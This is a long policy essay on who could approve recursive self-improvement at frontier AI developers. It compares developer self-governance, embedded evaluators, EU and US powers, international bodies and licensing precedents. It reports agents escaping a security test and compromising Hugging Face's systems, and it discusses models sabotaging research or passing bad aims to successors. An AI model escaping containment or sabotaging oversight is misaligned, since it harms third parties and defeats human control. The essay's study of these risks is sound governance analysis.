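None of these procedures is step approval. They concern models, whereas an improvement step may be a change to a dataset or an agent's tools. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the ones it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In case 3, the month of agent research could begin and end before anyone outside the company read about the model that did the work.

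### What happened when OpenAI stopped itself

The best argument for leaving approval to developers is that they know what they are approving. They have the logs, the unreleased models and the engineers who built them, and they can stop a training run in minutes. They have also sometimes used that power even when doing so hurt their own interests.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August it determined that Astra, then in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It kept its largest planned run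 on hold, and many other workloads stayed paused until they met new security rules. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, three weeks after that determination. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

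This shows that a developer can refuse itself permission. But OpenAI also decided when the danger began, wrote the new standards during the pause, judged that it had met them and lifted the hold. No outsider had to agree at any point, and none would have had the authority to object if OpenAI had taken three days instead of three weeks.

Only OpenAI officially interprets its thresholds, and outsiders already doubted how it applied them. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who argued in July that if the Hugging Face attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain much better how the threshold worked. Another expert thought that the Critical level might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one giving an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

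The self-improvement threshold gets even less outside scrutiny. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. It also criticizes OpenAI for never defining "superhuman research-scientist", though models already exceed people at some narrow research tasks.

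OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models below the High level for self-improvement. Yet by mid-August its agents were working more total hours than its researchers, which seems similar to giving every researcher an assistant. OpenAI may have good grounds for its rating, since running time doesn't measure useful work and newer models may account for some of those hours, but an outside approver would still want to see those grounds.

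### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's rules changed most in 2026. A 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* barred the company from deploying or even storing a model that had passed a capability threshold until the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic had committed to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with a version that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says the recommendations are what it would take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, but it no longer commits to following them unilaterally. It argues that this is a collective action problem, because if one developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the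 frontier.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has a model above the automated research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

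Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to plan for, and the pressure to approve a risky step would be greatest then. The company would rely on its own judgment, though the board and the trust would have to approve the risk report if comparisons with competitors were a major part of the argument. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing.

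Other developers' policies also allow them to take competitors' safeguards into account. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do so only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind can consider how well other companies protect similar models when it decides how much security is enough.

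In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI gives a qualified defence of Anthropic's change. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points count against relying on developers as approvers. If a promise to pause would not have survived competition, a manager's power to refuse a training method probably wouldn't either.

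Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who apply these rules, also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions in 2026 up to July, and it reworded the threshold for automated research in both April and July. These changes may all have been sensible corrections to a threshold that is hard to define, but a limit that the company can change as it gets close to reaching it is a weak substitute for a red line.

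### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

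The main charge against Anthropic is hypocrisy about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Max Tegmark, the institute's chair and a signatory, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that RSI is the company's competitive advantage. The institute also points to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which disclosed that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

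The institute campaigns against RSI, and its account leaves out much of Anthropic's side. In its policy, Anthropic says that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe, that the whole industry needs stronger rules, and that it will argue for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has also called for developers to slow down together. A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone while declining to follow it alone, as a business can support a carbon tax without paying one voluntarily.

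Whether Anthropic is right depends on how its rivals would react to a pause. If they would continue at the same speed, Anthropic would mostly just lose influence by pausing. If they are racing partly because Anthropic is, as Tegmark believes, a pause would slow them too. The signatures don't settle this, and Anthropic has a stake in the answer.

The executives have a conflict of interest even if they are sincere. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale. AI stocks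 had already fallen after the calls for a slowdown, a sign that investors disliked the idea.

Anthropic concedes much of the case for an outside approver in its own policy. It concludes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

### What embedded evaluators can do

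Some outsiders now have enough access to judge those arguments. Before this autumn, they mostly worked from documents that a company gave them. To review Anthropic's February risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). When METR published the review, it said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed there (METR, 2026). A reviewer can therefore have influence even without the power to decide.

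METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes a pilot exercise from February to March in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes they produce before they answer.

On 15 October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff employee-like access. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

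Embedded evaluators are only partly comparable to bank examiners, who report to a regulator that can order a bank to change course. The evaluators report to the company and the public, and they can't stop a training run. If METR concluded that the method in case 3 was dangerous, the manager could read its report and still sign the approval.

A veto would change these evaluators' position in ways they might not want. A company that invited them in could decline to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome refusal. Staff might also be less open with people who could stop their project than with people who only write about it. Anthropic's policy tries to protect its outside reviewers' independence by excluding organisations with a financial stake in the company and letting the trust approve which ones the company selects. These rules help reviewers report honestly, but a veto would need stronger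 protection, most obviously a law that stops the developer from dismissing a person who has just refused consent.

### The European Commission

The European Commission has such legal backing for at least some of what it might want to do. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A developer that wants European customers can't send the Commission away as it could an evaluator it had invited.

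These are powers to inspect and punish. The EU's AI Act doesn't require a developer to get the Commission's consent before training a general-purpose model or using one for research, so the Commission would normally act after the developer had decided. The threat of losing access to the EU market may still make a developer more careful beforehand.

It is also disputed whether the Commission has authority over research inside a company. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that this exclusion puts the July incidents, in which agents escaped from tests, outside the law. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well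 as its use.

The two provisions are easiest to reconcile for a model that a company eventually sells. Its provider has to account for risks that arose during development, even if the Commission couldn't have intervened at the time. A model that never leaves the company is much harder to fit under the Act, and it could do a great deal of RSI. An official answer may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

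OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with European and Californian rules. The risk assessments it describes currently apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight. The document lists self-improvement as one way people could lose control of a model, but it does not mention an outside body consenting to research that uses one.

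California's law partly covers internal use. Large developers must send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, which is only notification in the terms used earlier.

### The United States

The American government has less formal power over AI models than the EU but has used its power more forcefully. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

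On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, according to its report on the models. It had told the government about the partners' participation.

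After an episode like that, a developer may treat a voluntary review as compulsory. But if the developer could still go ahead once the 30 days ran out, the review would be closer to a veto than to approval.

The American arrangements also lack a published standard. In November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't prepare a safety case to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials refused a model for safety reasons or political ones.

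National governments also have conflicts of interest. They may want a developer's models for defence or depend on AI investment for economic growth. Martin cites a forecast that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Officials deciding whether to refuse a major training run would know that slowing AI investment might hurt the economy, and perhaps their party's chances at the next election.

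### Why control over release comes too late

The American powers used so far apply when a model leaves the company, and the EU's clearest sanction is to keep a model off the market. These measures suit dangers such as cyberattacks by customers, but they are poorly suited to RSI because a model can help build its successor without having any customers.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and plans to release it on 1 April. If the government gets access 30 days before release, it first sees the model on 2 March, 60 days after training ended. If agents based on the model make 300 accepted changes a week, as in the earlier example, they will have made about 2,600 by then. The government can still block the public release, but the changes may already be part of the model's successor. If the company decides not to release the model, the 30-day period never begins.

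An order to withdraw a model from sale has the same weakness. Unless it also covers use inside the company, the developer can put the computing power it would have used for customers into research. The order could then speed up the self-improvement that supporters of an approval clause want to slow.

To approve RSI, a regulator would therefore need powers at two earlier points, before a developer starts a major training run and before the finished model does any research. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, asks governments for something close to the first power. He wants them to require companies to guarantee safety before development as well as before release, and to halt RSI altogether. Proposals for a new licensing agency would give the job of approval to that agency.

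### The call for an international institution

A national regulator can't approve research in another country, which gives every government an excuse not to be strict with its own companies. On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders asked UN members, in a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland, to "explore creating" an international institution. It could set standards, support verification and call governments together once AI crosses capability thresholds.

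That institution would not give approval. Its members would meet after someone had crossed a threshold, and the call doesn't suggest they could order a developer to stop. Its proposals for companies are mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, so they have the same weakness as national rules that start at release.

Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed the call on the first day, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States and China, whose companies lead AI development, did not sign that day. Nor did France or the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The call remained open to other governments.

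America's absence was deliberate. At the UN that week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's statement. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. American companies were asking for more coordination than their government would accept, though common tests are a much weaker measure than requiring a foreign body's consent.

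China's own *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI to remain under human control, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither proposal would require developers to get an international body's consent before training a model. China's interest in such institutions suggests it might join one, but it doesn't show that China would let inspectors into its companies.

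*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a campaigning non-profit in California, contains a more demanding draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, keep track of AI chips and prohibit research that brings AI closer to human-level general ability. This would avoid most of the difficulty over approval, because very little research would be left to approve. Somebody would still have to decide which research the treaty prohibited, and the two governments would have to trust that decision.

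Even an institution that only convenes states would need agreed thresholds for when to convene them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, there is no consensus on which signals of RSI should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The three developers' frameworks support this, since they would trigger the alarm at different times.

Diplomacy may also be too slow. In November, governments gave experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons. A developer that reached OpenAI's Critical level and kept producing a generation of improvement every four weeks would produce 26 generations in that time. An international body could keep up only if governments had agreed on its standards and powers in advance and its staff could refuse consent without calling a conference.

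### How the candidates compare

The table describes each candidate as it stands in December 2026, not as a better-designed version might be.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the research | Independence | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Best, though staff may not understand all AI-run work | Weakest | Hours or days | One company |
| A national regulator | Depends on access and technical staff | Free of the company's profits, but not of national rivalry | Weeks or months | Companies in its territory or market, mainly at release |
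| An international body | None yet, as no such body exists | Could balance rival governments | Probably months or years | Potentially all major developers, if the US and China join |

No candidate does well on every criterion, and some trade-offs are hard to avoid. An approver learns most about AI research by working closely with the people who do it, but this can make the approver less independent. A body that covers more countries has to satisfy more governments, which usually makes it slower.

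They could also split the job. For case 3, a company could approve the agents' experiments on small trial models, because it can judge these quickly and undo most of them. A national regulator could decide on the full-scale training run and on whether the finished model may do research. It would make few such decisions a year, so it could spend weeks on each. An international body could set a common minimum standard, so that work refused in one country wouldn't just move to a company in another.

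Embedded evaluators could provide the knowledge that a regulator lacks. They already see unreleased models and internal records, and their reports could go to an official who can refuse approval. For this to work, the law would have to cover internal use and require developers to admit the evaluators. But engineers who knew that their conversations might lead to a refusal would choose their words more carefully. A regulator could reduce this problem by protecting staff who report concerns and by relying on logs that the company can't edit, so that it depends less on what people are willing to tell it.

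The developer would also still decide when to call the regulator, unless the regulator defined what counts as a major step and checked some of the runs that the developer had classified as minor.

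## Bans that work as licensing systems

A law that required a regulator's consent for every major step would have the same form as the rules many countries have for medicines and house building, which prohibit an activity without permission. People don't usually call those rules bans. Whether an approval clause amounts to a ban or a licensing system depends on who can get permission and on what grounds.

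### Permission as a right or as an exception

German administrative law distinguishes two versions of this form. A preventive ban (*präventives Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*) forbids people to start an activity without permission so that officials can check each case first. The legislature has no objection to the activity itself, and anyone who meets the legal conditions is entitled to permission and can sue for it. The textbook example is a building permit, which officials must grant if the plans comply with the law.

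In a repressive ban (*repressives Verbot mit Befreiungsvorbehalt*), the legislature considers the activity harmful and generally wants nobody to do it. An authority can make exceptions, but nobody has a right to one. Under Germany's Narcotics Act, for example, the federal drugs institute may permit the use of LSD only exceptionally, for science or another public interest, so even a chemist with a well-run laboratory isn't entitled to a permit.

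Some laws fall in between. Germany's Atomic Energy Act lists conditions for a nuclear licence, but the Federal Constitutional Court accepted in its 1978 Kalkar decision that officials may refuse a licence even if the applicant meets them all. In 2002 the German parliament ended new licences for commercial nuclear power plants. The basic rule that nobody may run a reactor without permission stayed the same, but it became a ban for new plants.

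The approval clause could be either a repressive or a preventive ban. Calling it a red line suggests a repressive ban, since red lines are for things that nobody should normally do. The later demand to limit RSI "until it can be done safely" is closer to a preventive ban, because the objection disappears once the work is safe.

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to approve the training method from case 3, the month of agent research. Under a preventive ban, the regulator must approve it once the company's safety case meets the legal standard, even if the regulator thinks the world doesn't need a more capable model yet. Under a repressive ban, the regulator could refuse for that reason alone.

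If the company had to prove safety, the difference would hardly matter at present, because the company would fail either way: current tests can't establish that a model's aims are sound. Once the tests improved, a preventive ban would let companies take one RSI step after another, as fast as they could produce the evidence.

### Embryo research in the UK

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 combines a licensing system with outright bans. Section 3 forbids creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) may license research only if it considers the work necessary or desirable for one of the purposes listed in the Act, such as treating infertility. It must also be satisfied that the research needs to use embryos. A research licence lasts at most three years and names a person responsible for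 the work.

Section 3 also lists things that no licence can authorise. Researchers may not put a human embryo in an animal, or keep a human embryo after the primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears. The Act treats the streak as present after 14 days at the latest. Doing something that no licence could authorise carries up to ten years in prison, compared with up to two for other unlicensed work.

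In 2002 the HFEA refused a request to select an embryo solely so that the baby would be a tissue match for a sick brother, Charlie Whitaker. It relaxed that policy two years later. It could do so because it had made the rule itself, whereas only Parliament can change the 14-day limit.

That limit works partly because it is easy to count to 14. AI research has no equally simple measure that tracks the danger. A drafter could still copy the structure by requiring a licence for most AI-run research and listing a few acts that no licence can authorise. Letting agents start training runs without a person's consent, as in case 5, would be an obvious candidate for the list.

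### Nuclear reactors in the United States

Section 101 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to build, own or operate a reactor without a licence. Under Section 103, the regulator, now the NRC, "shall issue" commercial licences to applicants who meet its conditions, including its safety standards. This resembles a German preventive ban, except that the same section forbids a licence if the NRC thinks issuing it would be "inimical" to national security or public health and safety, which leaves the NRC considerable room for judgment.

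The applicant has to prove its case. In January 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down the start-up Oklo's application for a small reactor in Idaho because the company hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems, not because it had found the reactor dangerous. If the regulator had carried the burden of proof, Oklo might have won. The company was still free to apply again, so a refusal doesn't have to end a line of work.

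Nuclear reactors traditionally need one permit for construction and another for operation. This suits technology whose safety is hard to judge from a plan, which includes AI models. But an operator normally can't start a reactor by accident while building it, whereas a company might use a partly trained model for research before anyone has decided whether to approve its use.

The Act offers private companies no licence to make atomic weapons. Making one carries a prison sentence of at least 25 years, compared with a maximum of ten for building a reactor without a licence.

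### Dangerous gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or other organism so that it acquires new abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of these experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals. The framework had eight criteria, including that the benefits had to justify the risks and that there had to be no safer method that was equally effective. The department reviewed only a handful of projects under it, because few proposals reached the reviewers.

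A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required officials to replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and suspended federally funded research of this kind elsewhere. Agencies could make exceptions but had to report them to the White House science office for review. The order defined dangerous research by seven possible outcomes, including greater transmissibility, but gave no criteria for granting an exception.

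In German terms, the order turned something like a preventive ban into a repressive one. Under the order, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies in July 2025, including work on tuberculosis. The 120-day deadline passed in September without a replacement policy, so the temporary measure continued past its planned end.

The order relies mainly on funding for enforcement. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years, but a privately funded laboratory has little to lose. A similar rule would barely constrain frontier developers, because they pay for their research with private investment.

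### What gives a ban with exceptions its content

These precedents suggest five things to look for in an approval clause.

| | Embryos (UK) | Reactors (US) | Gain-of-function (US, since May 2025) | Beijing approval clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for permission | Listed purposes, need for embryos | Detailed safety rules | None in the order | None |
| Burden of proof | Applicant | Applicant | Whoever wants an exception | Developer |
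| Power to refuse | Independent authority | Independent commission | Funding agencies | Nobody named |
| Actual refusals | Tissue matching, 2002 | Oklo, 2022 | Dozens of suspended studies | No body applies the clause |
| Penalties | Up to 2 years in prison, or 10 for acts no licence allows | Up to 10 years in prison | Loss of funding | None |

The burden of proof matters most where the science is uncertain, because whoever bears it loses when evidence is missing. The Beijing scientists got this part right, but the burden has no effect until somebody has the power to decide that a developer hasn't met it.

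The gain-of-function order shows that a ban can be strict without published criteria, but such a ban has the same weakness as the American government's unpublished framework for testing AI models.

### Bans that wait for a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories ranged from Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

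This is a moratorium without a licensing system. A company can't apply for an exception, and even a perfect safety case for its own model wouldn't end the ban unless scientists in general were persuaded and the public agreed. People might also reject superintelligence for reasons other than safety. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, or whether anyone would need permission after the ban ended.

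Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the statement in a draft bill of March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026). The bill would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The end of the moratorium would at least be easy to recognise, because everyone can see whether Congress has passed a law. But the moratorium wouldn't stop a developer from using its existing computers for RSI.

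### The Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and then require permission for advanced systems.

The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed during the month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the later bill text covers a system that beats people at most tasks. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

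The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

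This third layer is a licensing system, but RSI would mostly fall outside it. The bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, mentions no exception for approved work. The equivalent in the UK embryo law would be an act that no licence can authorise.

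Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The objection is strong, though a court might read the bill more narrowly. Automating "the process" of AI research could mean automating all of it, and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Nothing published by Anthropic or OpenAI suggests that their models can do all of the research. But "greatly accelerate" is harder to read narrowly, and few companies would risk prison sentences on how a judge might interpret "greatly".

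Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which means being forced out of existence. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although the Atomic Energy Act's penalty is higher.

Sanders has introduced the bill in the Senate as S. 5493. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" against RSI alone, which he thought might attract Republicans. Such a bill would have to define RSI, which the September bill did not do.

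### Khanna's plan and the bills of December

The proposal closest to an approval clause is the Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna announced in late September. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that independently change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the ban would last until both federal guardrails existed and an agency approved the activity.

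The second condition matters more because a company would still need consent after the rules existed, whereas new rules would end the Sanders-Casar pause for everyone. Under Khanna's plan, that consent would come from outside the company, as in the strongest reading of "without human approval". The agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors inside each frontier developer would report to the agency, unlike today's embedded evaluators.

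It is unclear from Khanna's summary whether a company that met the guardrails would be entitled to approval. If so, the ban is preventive, and RSI would become an ordinary licensed activity once the agency had written its rules. If the agency could still refuse such a company, the ban is repressive. By early December there was no sign that Khanna had introduced the bill.

Two other proposals had more detailed texts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had published an outline through Rep. Sara Jacobs's office on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). MONITOR would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which is too late to control research that uses the model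 internally.

The SAFE draft would have models tested before internal use as well. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to obey limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would leave that decision to the center rather than impose a ban itself. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

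| Proposal | What it does about self-improvement | What would permit it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Bans superintelligence, with no separate rule for RSI | Scientific consensus and public support | Public appeal |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Bans systems that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | No exception | Introduced |
| Khanna's plan | Bans self-improving models | Federal guardrails and an agency's approval | Announced |
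| MONITOR Act | Requires a licence to release advanced models | The regulator's approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Lets a regulator require human oversight and limit growth | Compliance with the regulator's limits | Discussion draft |

Other bills stop short of requiring permission. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. This would give the government a veto. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal officials track self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In the UK, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligence, but it is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely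 become law.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any federal bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress and may change the wording.

California may act sooner. Legislation introduced there on 7 December includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a limit on the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers could devote to RSI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limit every quarter. Companies would not need approval for research within the limit, but exceeding it would be illegal even if every step had been safe.

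### Objections to licensing

Critics of licensing worry that the companies will capture the regulator. Large developers can afford lawyers, insurance and resident auditors more easily than their smaller rivals, and they know more than the officials who judge them. They also lobby over the rules. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only when the risk is imminent and catastrophic. A regulator with this limit could rarely refuse an RSI step, since a hidden flaw might do no harm until several models later.

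This is a good reason to keep companies from writing the criteria. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and FAR.AI asked for binding government standards and independent audits. The embryo law goes further. It bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the HFEA and limits them to less than half of the other seats, so the authority has their expertise but they don't control it. A government regulator can also have conflicting duties, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split it up in 1974. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a similar conflict if it also had to keep America ahead of China.

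Developers now approve their own research, so the status quo doesn't protect against capture either. A captured regulator would at worst make similar decisions, though its official approval might reassure the public more than it should.

Another objection is that approval becomes a habit. Officials see the same companies every few months, nothing goes wrong, and refusals start to seem unreasonable. A record with no refusals is suspicious, but it is weak evidence when the regulator makes few decisions. Suppose it decides 12 applications a year and each has a 5% chance of deserving refusal. Even a perfect regulator would then refuse none in 54% of years. Good regulation can also discourage bad applications or lead companies to withdraw them. Outsiders would learn more from published reasons, which show what evidence the regulator demanded and what conditions it attached.

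The objection about moral force is harder to answer. Part of the purpose of a red line is to make some acts unthinkable, but a licensing system allows them with official approval. Once a government has licensed one RSI programme, a competitor will ask why it can't have a licence too, and under a preventive ban that would be a fair question.

The precedents suggest that a licensing system can coexist with a strong taboo if the law keeps the two separate. Americans can get a licence for a reactor, but this hasn't made private atomic weapons more acceptable. British researchers have worked on embryos under licence since the early 1990s, and the 14-day limit has survived. In 2024 the HFEA itself proposed extending the limit to 28 days, but that would require a public vote in Parliament. An AI regulator that could change its own limits could make the same kind of change without a vote.

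## Whether the danger lies in autonomy or in speed

An approval clause targets AI systems that act without people, and it limits speed only if approval takes time or the approver sometimes refuses. Suppose an independent regulator approves every major improvement step at a frontier developer, and every decision is right on the evidence. If the steps come quickly enough, the company's models could still go from helping with research to surpassing experts in almost every field within a year or two, and few people outside the company would have had time to prepare.

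### The two arguments

The argument from autonomy supports an approval clause:

1. Developers can't reliably tell whether a model's aims are sound.
2. A model with bad aims that does research unsupervised can sabotage the work or pass those aims to its successor.
3. The successor does more of the next round of research and is harder to check, so the flaw becomes harder to find and remove.
4. Therefore people should approve each step before it takes effect.

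The argument from speed supports a different kind of rule:

1. If AI systems do most of the research, AI could advance far faster than it has so far.
2. Safety researchers, governments and rival countries need time to adapt, and much of that time can't be shortened.
3. Very capable AI is dangerous in a world that hasn't adapted to it, even if the models do what their developers want.
4. A signature doesn't slow the research.
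5. Therefore rules should limit the pace, whoever signs.

Clymer and colleagues worry about both autonomy and speed, and either danger can exist without the other. If AI agents spent ten years improving a model with nobody checking, governments would have plenty of time to respond, but a hidden flaw could survive in every version. Fast progress, even under careful supervision, could give criminals new ways to attack hospitals before anyone had fixed the hospitals' software.

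One objection to the second premise of the speed argument is that AI can also speed up safety research. It already does so where researchers can score the results. But AI systems are still poor at judging which safety research is worth doing, and faster research doesn't make a parliament pass laws sooner.

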